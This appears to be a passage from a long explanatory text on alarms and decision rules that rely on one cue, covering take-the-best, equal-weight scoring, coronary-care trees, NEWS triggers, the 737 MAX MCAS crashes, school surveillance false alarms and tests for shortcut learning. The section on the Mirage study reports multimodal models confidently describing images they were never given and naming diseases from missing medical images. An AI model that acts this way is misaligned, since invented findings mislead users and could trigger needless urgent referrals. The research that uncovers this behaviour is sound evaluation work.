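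Two other methods that added up the cues scored only about 62%. They did worse because they sometimes chose a city the simulated person had never heard of over a familiar one. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave both methods take the best's recognition rule, so the gap did not come from deciding on one cue.

The contest also shows why a rule needs more than its most valid cue. When one of the two cities is the national capital, it is always the larger, but this cue distinguishes between the cities in only 2% of pairs. The university cue is much less valid but distinguishes between them in 51% of pairs.

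### Twenty datasets and overfitting

Regression calculated its weights from the same cities on which it was tested, so the contest could not show how the methods would do on new cases. In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein published a comparison across 20 datasets that included such a test. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages:

| Method | Cues used | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
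|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal-weight sum | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Cues in random order, stop at the first that discriminates | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression scored highest on the data it was fitted to but lost nine points on new data, while the other methods lost four. It *overfitted* because it has to estimate a weight for every cue, and each weight partly reflects chance patterns in the data. The take-the-best rule estimates only which way each cue points and how the cues rank, which it can get roughly right even from a small sample.

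The take-the-best rule also beat the equal-weight sum. Overfitting does not explain this result, because the equal-weight sum has even less to estimate, so Todd and Gigerenzer point to the structure of the data. When the importance of the cues falls off steeply, as with the validities of 95%, 80% and 60%, a rule that relies on the best cue will do well, while a rule that weights all cues equally will sometimes let two poor cues override a good one.

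The rule in the last row also decides on a single cue, but it picks the cue at random and does six points worse than take the best. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing which cues are good, and that requires measuring them.

The advantage of simple rules over complex methods also depends on the amount of data. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) report that, on the German cities data, the take-the-best rule nearly always outperforms methods that need more computation when the learning sample is small. This result may not apply to a hospital with millions of records.

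For escalation, a more serious limitation is that the "new data" were unseen portions of the same 20 datasets. Like the random split in the helpline example, this kind of test cannot expose a shortcut. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that important cues tend to stay important when conditions change, as April stays rainy in northern places from year to year. That is plausible for weather, but it was false for the pneumonia model, whose strongest cue was the hospital where the X-ray was taken.

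### Simple sums of several cues

If the trouble with regression is that it estimates too many weights, another solution is to keep all the cues and stop estimating the weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, made the case for this. He put the cues on a common scale, made sure that each pointed in the right direction, and added them up with equal weights. The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 1 would be perfect:

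| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than the human judges in all four rows and better than regression in three, though the two rows on grades cover the same 90 students. Dawes gives a rule of thumb that regression needs at least 15 or 20 cases per cue to outperform equal weights. The data on grades had nine cases per cue, while the psychiatric data, where regression did much better, had 78 (861 patients and 11 test scores).

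Equal weights work because moderate errors in the weights hardly change the ranking of cases, as long as each weight has the correct sign. Even random weights did about as well as statistical models of how the judges weighed the cues. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which cues to consider but bad at combining them.

One of his examples shows what a single cue can miss. Among 27 people who kept records of their own relationships, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments had a correlation of 0.40 with how happy they said they were, but neither rate was a significant predictor by itself. The group was small, but the result makes sense because a couple who argue twice a week may be happy or miserable, depending on what else they do.

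In a footnote, Dawes also reports a case in which a single cue did well. Bank loan officers saw five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which firms would go bankrupt. Their judgments were correct for about 74% of the firms on average. Using the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was about 80% accurate, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better. Regression-type models were about 78% accurate on new cases. The difference between 80% and 78% is about one firm, and Dawes may have picked out the ratio after seeing how well it did, so this is better evidence that the ratio outperforms loan officers than that it outperforms the models.

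### When one cue loses

Combining cues can improve accuracy when the cues make different errors. Suppose five cues each point to the right answer 70% of the time and err independently. A rule that follows the majority is right 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a rule that uses one cue. If the five cues always agreed, the majority would also be right 70% of the time, so checking the other four would not improve accuracy.

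One-cue rules should therefore do worst when several cues are about equally predictive, each adds new information, and there is enough data to confirm which outcome each one predicts. Triage often meets these conditions. In the asthma case that ChatGPT Health under-triaged, low oxygen, slightly raised carbon dioxide and weak breathing were worrying mainly in combination.

### Trees for coronary care

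Take-the-best compares two options, but an alarm has to classify a single case. A *fast-and-frugal tree* adapts the idea to this task by using a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. At least one answer to each question is an exit, which leads directly to a decision. Which decisions the exits lead to determines which errors the tree makes. If all the early exits lead to the emergency department, the tree will miss few emergencies but raise many false alarms.

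Gigerenzer and Goldstein cite a decision tree that classified heart attack patients as high or low risk using three yes-or-no cues. It was more accurate than standard statistical methods that used up to 19 variables.

The best-known example comes from a rural hospital in Michigan, where doctors sent about 90% of patients with a suspected heart attack to the coronary care unit, though only about a quarter of those admitted were having one. The tree for these patients starts with the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Patients with a change in one part of the trace, the ST segment, go to coronary care. Those without the change go to an ordinary bed unless chest pain is their main complaint. If it is, they go to coronary care only if they have at least one of a short list of other warning signs. On the hospital's patients, the tree caught more of the heart attacks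 than the doctors did and sent fewer patients without heart attacks to coronary care. It also beat the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a set of probability charts based on logistic regression.

*What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997) reports a trial of the charts, though people often cite it as a trial of the tree. Junior doctors had cards with the charts in alternate weeks, and the cards made no difference. Use of the coronary care unit had already dropped sharply at least six months earlier, after a talk that explained the instrument. The odds of being sent there fell to about a sixth, which would turn a rate of 90% into about 60%. By then, the doctors' decisions were as accurate as the instrument at its best, with or without the cards.

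Green and Mehr suggest that the talk had directed the doctors' attention to the relevant facts. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes at the hospital, but there is independent evidence that doctors were relying on the wrong information. *Influence of Pseudodiagnostic Information on the Evaluation of Ischemic-Heart-Disease* examined the records of 787 emergency patients at two community hospitals. A history of high blood pressure multiplied the odds of admission by 7.9, while ST-segment changes multiplied them by only 4.0. High blood pressure makes heart disease more likely over the years, but it is little help in deciding whether a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack.

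Contrary to Dawes's generalisation, these doctors were not good at choosing what to look at, and they gave one cue too much weight. The tree may have beaten them mainly because it began with a better cue, and a sum of its cues might have done as well.

The evidence for the tree also comes from one small hospital, where the trial year included only 89 patients. A patient whose heart attack causes neither chest pain nor an ST-segment change goes to an ordinary bed after the second question. That may be acceptable in a hospital that sees few such patients, but other hospitals would have to check before using the tree.

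### One extreme vital sign or the total

Hospital wards have used both kinds of rule side by side. In the UK's National Early Warning Score (NEWS), nurses score each vital sign, such as pulse or breathing rate, from 0 to 3 depending on how far it is from normal, then add the scores. The Royal College of Physicians, which issued NEWS in 2012, recommended calling a doctor when the total reaches 5 or any single sign scores 3. The 2017 revision, NEWS2, kept a trigger for a single score of 3.

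The two triggers pick out different patients. Someone breathing 25 times a minute but otherwise normal scores 3 for breathing and 3 in total, so only the single-sign trigger applies. Someone with a breathing rate of 22 (2 points), a pulse of 115 (2 points) and a temperature of 38.5 °C (1 point) has a total of 5, with no single sign scoring 3.

Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high*, tested the single-sign trigger by calculating the risk of a serious outcome within 24 hours for patients with totals of 3, 4 and 5, separately for those with and without a single score of 3. A patient with a total of 5 or more gets a doctor anyway, so the trigger changes the decision only at totals of 3 and 4. It would be worth having if the patients it flags at those totals were in as much danger as patients with a total of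 5. The researchers found that the total was the better guide to risk.

They also compared the workload from the full protocol with that from the total alone. The single-sign trigger can only add calls, and the number can grow quickly because any of several signs can set it off. If each of six signs were extreme in 2% of harmless readings and the signs varied independently, 11% of harmless readings would trigger a call. Real vital signs tend to move together, so the true figure would be lower, but a list of single-sign triggers will always produce more false alarms than any one trigger alone.

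Any such comparison must also measure workload, because a rule can catch more patients simply by triggering more calls. Smith, Prytherch and colleagues measured workload in *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency*, which compared NEWS with medical emergency team criteria, lists of limits that prompt a call to an emergency team when crossed. They counted cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and deaths within 24 hours of a reading.

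As with the pneumonia records, treatment can distort the results of these studies. Nurses and doctors respond to alarming readings, and timely treatment can prevent a cardiac arrest. If staff react faster to one extreme reading than to several mildly abnormal ones, an extreme sign will look safer in the records than it would be without treatment. This could have made the single-sign trigger look less useful than it is, but the scores alone don't show by how much.

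The single-sign trigger also treats all signs alike. A patient who suddenly becomes unresponsive but whose other signs are normal has a total score of 3, and a sensible nurse would act without waiting for two more points. A slightly fast breathing rate with the same score is much less alarming. Keeping the trigger for some signs and dropping it for others would be reasonable, but that requires measuring the risk for each sign separately.

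### When one signal is enough

Under the cost rule from the first section, a yes-or-no cue is enough to decide by itself exactly when two conditions hold. First, the probability that action is needed is above the threshold when the cue is present and below it when the cue is absent. Second, no other cue would move enough cases across the threshold to justify the effort of checking it.

People often justify one-cue alarms by saying that misses are much worse than false alarms. This supports acting when the cue is present. If a missed fire is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, a smoke alarm should go off whenever the chance of a fire is above about 0.1%, and when there is smoke the chance is well above that. But the same low threshold makes it harder to justify doing nothing when the cue is absent. Among the helpline's familiar users, 2.3% of messages without the keyword came from people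 in crisis, which is below the 10% threshold used earlier. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 1%, and leaving those messages in the queue would be a mistake.

When misses are very harmful, one signal can be enough reason to act, but its absence is seldom enough reason not to. Under NEWS, one extreme sign can be enough to call a doctor, but a normal sign never rules out a call based on the total score. The keyword rule, by contrast, treats the absence of a keyword as enough reason not to act.

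Both probabilities have to be measured where the rule will be used. The take-the-best rule does not prevent reliance on cues that fail elsewhere, because a cue's validity is only a correlation in a particular set of cases. Having a football team, for example, is correlated with a city's size but does not make the city large. Given the chest X-rays from the earlier example, take the best would have ranked the metal token near the top and failed at the next hospital, just as the neural network did.

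A justified one-cue rule and a shortcut can therefore have the same form. The justified rule is supported by evidence that its cue works on the cases it now decides, and people can collect that evidence again when the patients or users change. With a written rule, they know which cue to check. The developers of a trained model may not know which cue it relies on, and so may not know what to measure.

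## Incident reports from deployed alarms and automatic controls

A rule that relies on one signal can fail badly even when its developers know which signal it uses. A well-documented example is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor gave a high reading. MCAS was central to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

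Accident investigators can trace the whole path from a signal to the harm, including what people did along the way, which few experiments do. But investigators start from cases that ended badly, so their findings give little idea of how often a signal misleads a system.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than its predecessor's and sit higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, this made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow in a few unusual conditions, such as when the aircraft approaches a stall. To restore the required feel, Boeing added MCAS, software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

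MCAS responded to the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft has a sensor for it on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. MCAS activated if that sensor gave a high reading while the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand.

If the reading stayed wrongly high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. The pilot would correct the movement with an electric switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. MCAS did not account for the stabiliser's current position, so several commands in a row could push the nose down further than the pilots could counter by pulling on the column.

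### The last two flights of a Lion Air aircraft

On 26 October 2018, speed and altitude warnings appeared on the captain's display of a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Tianjin to Manado. Two days later, in Denpasar, engineers replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. A mistake in an earlier repair had made the replacement read 21 degrees too high. The FAA notes that the test in the standard installation procedure would have revealed the error, but Indonesian investigators could not establish that anyone had done it properly.

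On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the electric trim. FlightGlobal reports that investigators thought knowing about the new sensor may have helped the crew. After landing, they reported some of the faults but did not mention switching off the trim, or that the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, had been active throughout the flight. The next crew did not know about the control problems.

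That crew took off from Jakarta on the morning of 29 October. The flight recorder shows that the two sensors already disagreed by about 21 degrees at 80 knots, 24 seconds before the aircraft left the ground. The aircraft had the information needed to catch the fault, but MCAS did not compare the two readings. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to have an alert for such disagreements, but the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display, and it did not work on this aircraft.

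The crew instead got a set of secondary warnings. Fortune (2018) reported that the stick shaker activated on the captain's side but not on the co-pilot's. The faulty reading also affected the captain's airspeed and altitude displays, so one wrong signal looked like several separate problems. At one point the captain's altimeter showed 340 feet while the first officer's showed 570. The crew started the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds and did not recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself. Neither the flight manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS. All 189 people on board died.

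Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, reports that investigators attributed the crash to a combination of design and certification shortcomings, maintenance problems and pilot errors. A proper sensor test, a full log entry or a working disagreement alert might have prevented it. Reliance on one sensor was not enough by itself to cause a crash, since the previous crew had the same fault and landed safely. Their flight also shows how selective accident records are, because before the crash the maintenance log contained only an incomplete entry about the fault.

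### The second crash and the redesign

On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. MCAS stayed the same, so safety still depended on pilots recognising its errors. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes four nose-down movements that the crew had not commanded. The investigation blamed a wrong reading from a single sensor and concluded that the crew could not have recovered without an applicable procedure or appropriate training.

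The part about procedures is debatable, because the FAA had supplied a procedure four months earlier. But the FAA later required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. In doing so, it came close to admitting that it had expected too much of pilots in its earlier order.

Authorities grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days of the second crash. An international panel found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function during certification, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. The FAA cleared the aircraft to return in November 2020, after Boeing had made these changes among others:

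| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | MCAS uses one at a time | MCAS uses both, and does not act on readings that differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repeated activation | Possible five seconds after the pilot releases the trim switch | One activation each time the angle of attack becomes high |
| Strength | Repeated commands can exceed what the pilots can counter with the column | A limit leaves the pilots enough control through the column |
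| Disagreement alert | Works only with an optional display | Works on every aircraft |

The error on the Lion Air aircraft was almost four times the new limit, so the comparison would have stopped MCAS from acting. With only two sensors, the software cannot determine which one is wrong, so it has to stop whenever they disagree. That is tolerable for MCAS because airliners rarely enter the conditions it was built for. A fire alarm that switched itself off whenever its sensors disagreed would be much less acceptable, because it could miss a fire.

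The comparison would also fail if both sensors were wrong by a similar amount. In that case, the limits on repetition and strength should still leave the pilots in control. Boeing said that the software changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from "ever happening again". This is plausible for the same chain of events. But the wider safety review found an extremely unlikely computer fault that could move the stabiliser without any sensor error, so Boeing added a separate monitor to catch it.

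### A gun alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police pointed guns at a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and handcuffed him. Omnilert's software, which searches images from the district's school cameras for guns, had flagged him as possibly carrying one. The Baltimore Banner reported that he had been chatting with friends after football practice and that police found only an empty crisp packet.

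The school's police officer, not the software, called the local precinct, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 three people had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the officer, who called the precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer from the precinct arrived at 7:23.

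Reviewers had therefore corrected the software's mistake 11 minutes before the principal's report. One of them worked with the county police, so someone connected to the department knew there was no gun. But the officers were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which didn't mention that the detection was uncertain or that the alert had been cancelled.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated how the principal had missed the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the later message cancelling the alert. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds.

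Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Under the district's rules, only the central safety staff decide whether to call the police, and everyone else receives it for information only. In practice, anyone who received the alert could start a police response.

### Two actions with different thresholds

The software had produced thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required telling the police. If the figure were 1%, the rule used for the helpline would justify acting on an alert only if a miss were more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A missed gun is easily that much worse than having a trained person look at a picture for a minute, so an alert can justify a review, but the case for having armed officers confront a teenager is far weaker.

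KCUR (2025) describes a competing system, ZeroEyes, in which a company employee checks the image before the school or the police receive an alert. This check would have prevented the failure at Kenwood if the employee had judged the image correctly. But it also delays every warning, and a minute or two could matter when the gun is real. Baltimore County's system warns staff in the building immediately.

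The district kept its system and focused on training. In November it retrained administrators and its police partners, and reminded school police officers of the after-hours procedure. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone would see alerts in the same format. Investigators could not verify the district's claim that it had trained administrators before introducing the system, because the district supplied no attendance records.

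These measures address the communication failure but don't change the detector. School officials said at the time that the software had worked as intended, which is defensible if it is meant to flag anything that might be a gun and let a person judge. Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security* (2025), relaying a local television report, describes another false alarm in the same county that November, but gives too little detail to tell whether communication failed again.

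### What the gun detector responded to

The explanations of the alert differ. The company told The Baltimore Banner that lighting and other problems with the image made the packet look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the software had responded to the student's hand movement, "including its position and angle", not to the packet. The student said he was holding the packet with "two hands and one finger out", ABC 17 News reported.

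These are all interpretations of one image, and paired tests would be better evidence. Testers could remove the packet from the image and leave the hand unchanged, then keep the packet and change the hand's angle. If the alert disappeared only in the second test, the inspector general would probably be right.

The student is Black, and his family suspects racial bias. The inspector general found no evidence of it, and The Baltimore Banner gives as the reason that the software looks at objects and does not consider race or gender. The software could still be biased, because image models can pick up cues that nobody has labelled, as the networks trained on faces apparently did. A single incident cannot show bias or rule it out. A proper check would compare how often the software raises false alarms about different groups of students who spend similar amounts of time on camera. The grandfather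 also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that he still believes the software is biased.

### Alerts about students' writing

Thousands of American schools use software that monitors students' school accounts and devices. According to Newsday, the software uses machine learning to look for signs of problems such as bullying, self-harm or suicide, then alerts school officials. Gaggle is one of the main suppliers.

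Schools in Lawrence, Kansas, provide some of the few public figures on how often such alerts are useful. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis in Fortune (2025). Homework therefore caused roughly a quarter of the non-issues.

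That leaves a precision of a little over a third, which is higher than that of the sepsis alerts. But officials may have counted an alert as an issue even when no student was in danger. The figures also do not measure recall, because they exclude worrying messages that the software missed. Lawrence may not be typical either. Fortune notes that companies do not disclose their false-alarm rates, so the public can learn them only where schools keep their own records.

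In one of the Lawrence cases, security guards took a student out of class for questioning over a picture. She told administrators that she had recently uploaded a photography portfolio, and she later worked out that the picture was a portrait of two girls in tank tops, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. The portfolio would have explained the picture, but it came up only after the guards had fetched her. Students have since sued the district over what they call "drag-net searches". District leaders told the Lawrence Journal-World that they would not comment on the case (*Lawrence school district sued in federal court*).

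Some responses are much harsher. The Morning Sun's *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students* describes the arrest of a 13-year-old girl after her offensive joke in an online chat triggered her school's software. Her mother agreed that the joke was wrong but had not expected an arrest. Flagging the message may have been reasonable, since a person who knew the context could then have decided it was a joke. As at Kenwood, the serious harm came from how people responded to the alert.

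### The case for the alerts

School officials argue that even a false alarm can be useful. In one year, Gaggle issued alerts on nearly 2,200 students in a Vancouver, Washington, school district, about 10% of enrolment. A counsellor there said the alerts let her meet students she might not otherwise have met, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation republished by Value the Markets. A false alarm that leads only to a friendly conversation does little harm, and preventing one suicide would outweigh a great many needless conversations.

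Supporters of gun detection make a similar case. Julian Jones, the Baltimore County councilman who had asked for the review of the Kenwood incident, said officials showed him examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes, but the joint statement with Baltimore County Public Schools does not describe them. Like stories of harm, such examples can show that something happened but not how often. They also depend on a judgement about what would have happened without the alert.

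The argument based on friendly conversations does not apply to an arrest or a compulsory psychiatric examination. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told the Associated Press that many children remember such examinations as traumatic. Monitoring also puts students' privacy at risk. Reporters investigating the software accidentally received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents that were not password-protected.

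At an arts school in the Vancouver district, communications from about one in four students triggered an alert. One girl had to see the principal after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. The high rate could mean that the software reacts to violent language without recognising fiction. It could also mean that arts students write more, or that more of them are in distress. Putting the same violent sentence in a story and in a message to a friend would test the first explanation.

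### Designed and learned dependence on one signal

Boeing's engineers designed MCAS to act on one sensor, just as the designers of a hospital warning score let one extreme vital sign trigger a call. Anyone with access to the design could see this dependence and ask what would happen if the signal were wrong. Investigators could later match the recorded sensor readings to the rule and explain each movement of the stabiliser.

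Investigators had to infer why the image triggered the gun detector's alert. Their explanation may be correct, but the incident alone cannot confirm it.

The two kinds of dependence also fail differently. MCAS responded to the right quantity, angle of attack, but failed because the measurement was wrong. A learned shortcut can fail even when the measurement is accurate, because the model relies on a feature that doesn't reliably indicate what it is meant to detect, such as the metal token in the chest X-rays.

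A second sensor of the same type can therefore expose a faulty measurement, but it does little to catch errors caused by a shortcut. If the hand's position did trigger the Kenwood alert, a second camera with a similar view would probably have led the model to the same mistake. The reviewers corrected the mistake by judging the same image differently.

One system can depend on a single signal both by design and through training, because developers choose what information a model receives and training determines how the model uses it. When a text monitor flags a violent sentence from an English assignment, the fault is in the design if the monitor's input didn't include the fact that it was an assignment, and in the training if the input included that fact but the model had learned to disregard it. Either fault could have produced the 200 homework alerts in Lawrence.

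## How reliance on one cue is detected

To find out which of these faults its text monitor has, a school district can usually examine only the alerts. The supplier can also rerun the monitor on edited messages, search the training data and inspect the model's inner workings. Each kind of access allows different tests, some of which can start before training begins.

### Screening the data

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a method that ranks the possible shortcuts in a dataset. It scores each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year an image was taken, on two measures.

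*Utility* is the amount the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute).

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty calculated as −Σ *p* log₂ *p* over the possible outcomes. In the helpline example, one message in ten comes from a person in crisis, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. Among familiar users, knowing whether a message contains "hopeless" lowers this to 0.26, so the keyword's utility is 0.21 bits. Among new users it is only 0.013 bits. (Drenkow and colleagues also adjust the measure for chance and for the number of categories.)

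*Detectability* is how well a model could work out the attribute from the input. The researchers train a separate model to predict the attribute, then calculate how much its predictions reveal about the true value in cases it has not seen. If the label affects the input, as when a disease changes a scan, they train one model for each label. Otherwise the model could predict the attribute just by recognising the disease.

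An attribute is a risk when it scores high on both measures. Drenkow and colleagues applied them to a collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
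| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Researchers resized every picture to the same dimensions, yet a model could still recover each picture's original height. It probably picked up traces of the camera or the clinic.

The utilities look tiny, so the researchers estimated how much attributes with such low values could harm a classifier's performance. They added an artificial mark to the pictures, varied how well it predicted the label, and reversed the link at test time. When the mark was about as useful as the attributes at the top of the table, the classifier's AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was easy to detect and its link with the label reversed completely.

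A high score does not prove that an attribute is a spurious cue. A specific plan in a helpline message, for example, would score high on both measures, and a good system should use it. Drenkow and colleagues accept that experts have to judge whether a cue is spurious. Low scores do not rule out shortcuts either, because G-AUDIT, like the medical audits, covers only recorded attributes.

The audit also shows only that a model *could* use a cue. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, addressed this by comparing its rankings with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models, and reported that it reliably found almost invisible artefacts. Finding out whether a particular deployed model uses a cue still requires testing that model.

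### Questions about missing pictures

In a *partial-input test*, a tester runs the model without the part of the input that should determine the answer. If the model still does well, the remaining input must contain cues to the answer.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% correctly without the images and 61.5% with them.

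The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On questions it had not seen, it beat every leading model tested, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had never received an X-ray, so it must have learned patterns in how people write such questions and answers.

Models often failed to mention that an image was missing. On a separate set of 200 questions, they confidently described non-existent images more than 60% of the time on average. When researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images they had not supplied, it named a disease more often than not. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the common answers, so a photograph that failed to upload could lead to an urgent referral.

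The 70% to 80% figure should be read with care, because part of any score can come from guessing. MicroVQA questions have five options, so guessing gives 20%. Without the images, GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its total score but only 57% of the part above 20%. The problem is worse on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%, which is already 71% of a score of 70%.

A model that can answer correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one, just as a doctor may guess the diagnosis from a patient's history and still look at the scan. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

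The wording of the test also matters. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. Benchmark designers often use such a prompt to remove questions that don't need the image, so they may be missing many of them. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as if an image were present. The model may also just answer more cautiously when told that the image is missing.

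B-Clean, the remedy proposed by Asadi and colleagues, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This cut MicroVQA from 1,042 questions to 240. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, which is worse than guessing. The filter therefore seems to have kept questions that have misleading text or are hard for other reasons, so the score is a poor measure of how well the model interprets images. Three models guessing independently would remove 49% of the questions from even a perfect five-option benchmark. Asadi and colleagues do warn that the scores are valid only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

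A model's score with the image minus its score without it is more informative than the ratio of the two. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that this difference ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten subject areas, so a model can depend heavily on images in one area and hardly at all in another. The paper suggests gradient starvation as a cause, in which the language part of the model, already well trained before training on images begins, leaves little error for the visual part to correct.

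### Leaked phrases in tribunal judgments

Ablation removes a suspect cue and leaves everything else in, which is the reverse of a partial-input test. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) used both methods on cases from the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers.

A model that forecasts legal outcomes is useful only before the decision, but researchers usually have to train it on text from judgments, which are written after the decision. Phrases such as "claimant failed to" can reveal the result. Watson and colleagues collected 33,158 claims, each with a short description and a summary of the facts, and trained models to predict a win, a loss or some other outcome.

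They scored the models by *macro-F1*. For each outcome,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the average over the three outcomes, here multiplied by 100. A rare outcome therefore counts as much as a common one. Law PhD students who read the same summaries scored about 51.

The main model was a linear classifier that used the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases. A language model went through these phrases and marked 200 as leaks. The researchers then tested what the 200 phrases could do alone and what happened without them:

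| Phrases used in training | Phrases available in the test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 suspected leaks | Only the 200 suspected leaks | 56.07 |
| All | All except the 200 | 60.85 |
| All except the 200 | All except the 200 | 61.62 |

The suspected leaks were almost sufficient by themselves, yet masking them cost the full model only 1.4 points.

### Why a sufficient cue may hardly be necessary

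Suppose three cues always agree and each is right 80% of the time. A model can reach 80% accuracy with any one of them. If it adds up all three, masking one changes none of its decisions, because the other two still indicate the same answer. Accuracy falls only when all three are masked.

The leakage-only test measures how much the phrases reveal by themselves, while the masking test measures how much they add to the rest of the text. Legal summaries contain a lot of overlapping information, so if one sentence says that a claimant "failed to" prove something, the next may well imply it too.

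A small drop after masking is weak evidence that a model does not rely on leaks, because the remaining signal could come from leaks that the list missed rather than from facts that a lawyer would know before the hearing.

The list of phrases was uncertain, since two legal reviewers who checked 30 of them agreed on only 73%. The language model agreed with one reviewer on 67% and with the other on 53%, which is little better than chance for a yes-or-no judgement. The study gives "unauthorised deduction from" as an example of a leak, but this looks like part of the name of a common type of claim, which everyone would know in advance. The score of 56.07 may therefore partly reflect legitimate information.

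Watson and colleagues take the 1.4-point drop as evidence that the model relied on the leaks. The test set had 1,128 claims, so some of the drop could be chance, and masking any 200 useful phrases would probably have lowered the score somewhat. Masking 200 other phrases of similar frequency would have been a helpful comparison.

The last row of the table shows that a new model can learn the task about as well without the listed phrases. This is encouraging for developers, but it does not show what the original model was using.

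### Changing one fact at a time

Masking can leave text that no one would write, and it tests only whether the suspected cue matters. Paired tests with natural wording avoid both problems.

For a claim about unpaid wages, a tester could write two versions of the case that keep the judge's phrasing but differ in whether the employer had paid. A second pair could keep the payment the same and change only the phrasing. If a model relied on the phrasing, its output would change only in the second pair. The tester has to change every sentence that hints at the outcome, though, or the remaining hints will hide the effect, as they do in ablation.

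Knowing which constraint a test is about can also bias a grader. The grader may expect every good answer to apply the constraint, but in half of the cases it is absent and applying it is a mistake. This would explain why GPT-5.4 graded those cases in CORE-100 so badly when it knew the constraint, and it is a good reason not to tell graders which constraint is being tested. Escalation systems often need no grader, because the log records whether a call went out.

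### Maps, neurons and probes

A *saliency map* colours each part of an input by its influence on the output. The simplest kind calculates how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the map highlights a metal token on a chest X-ray, the developers learn about a cue they may never have thought to test.

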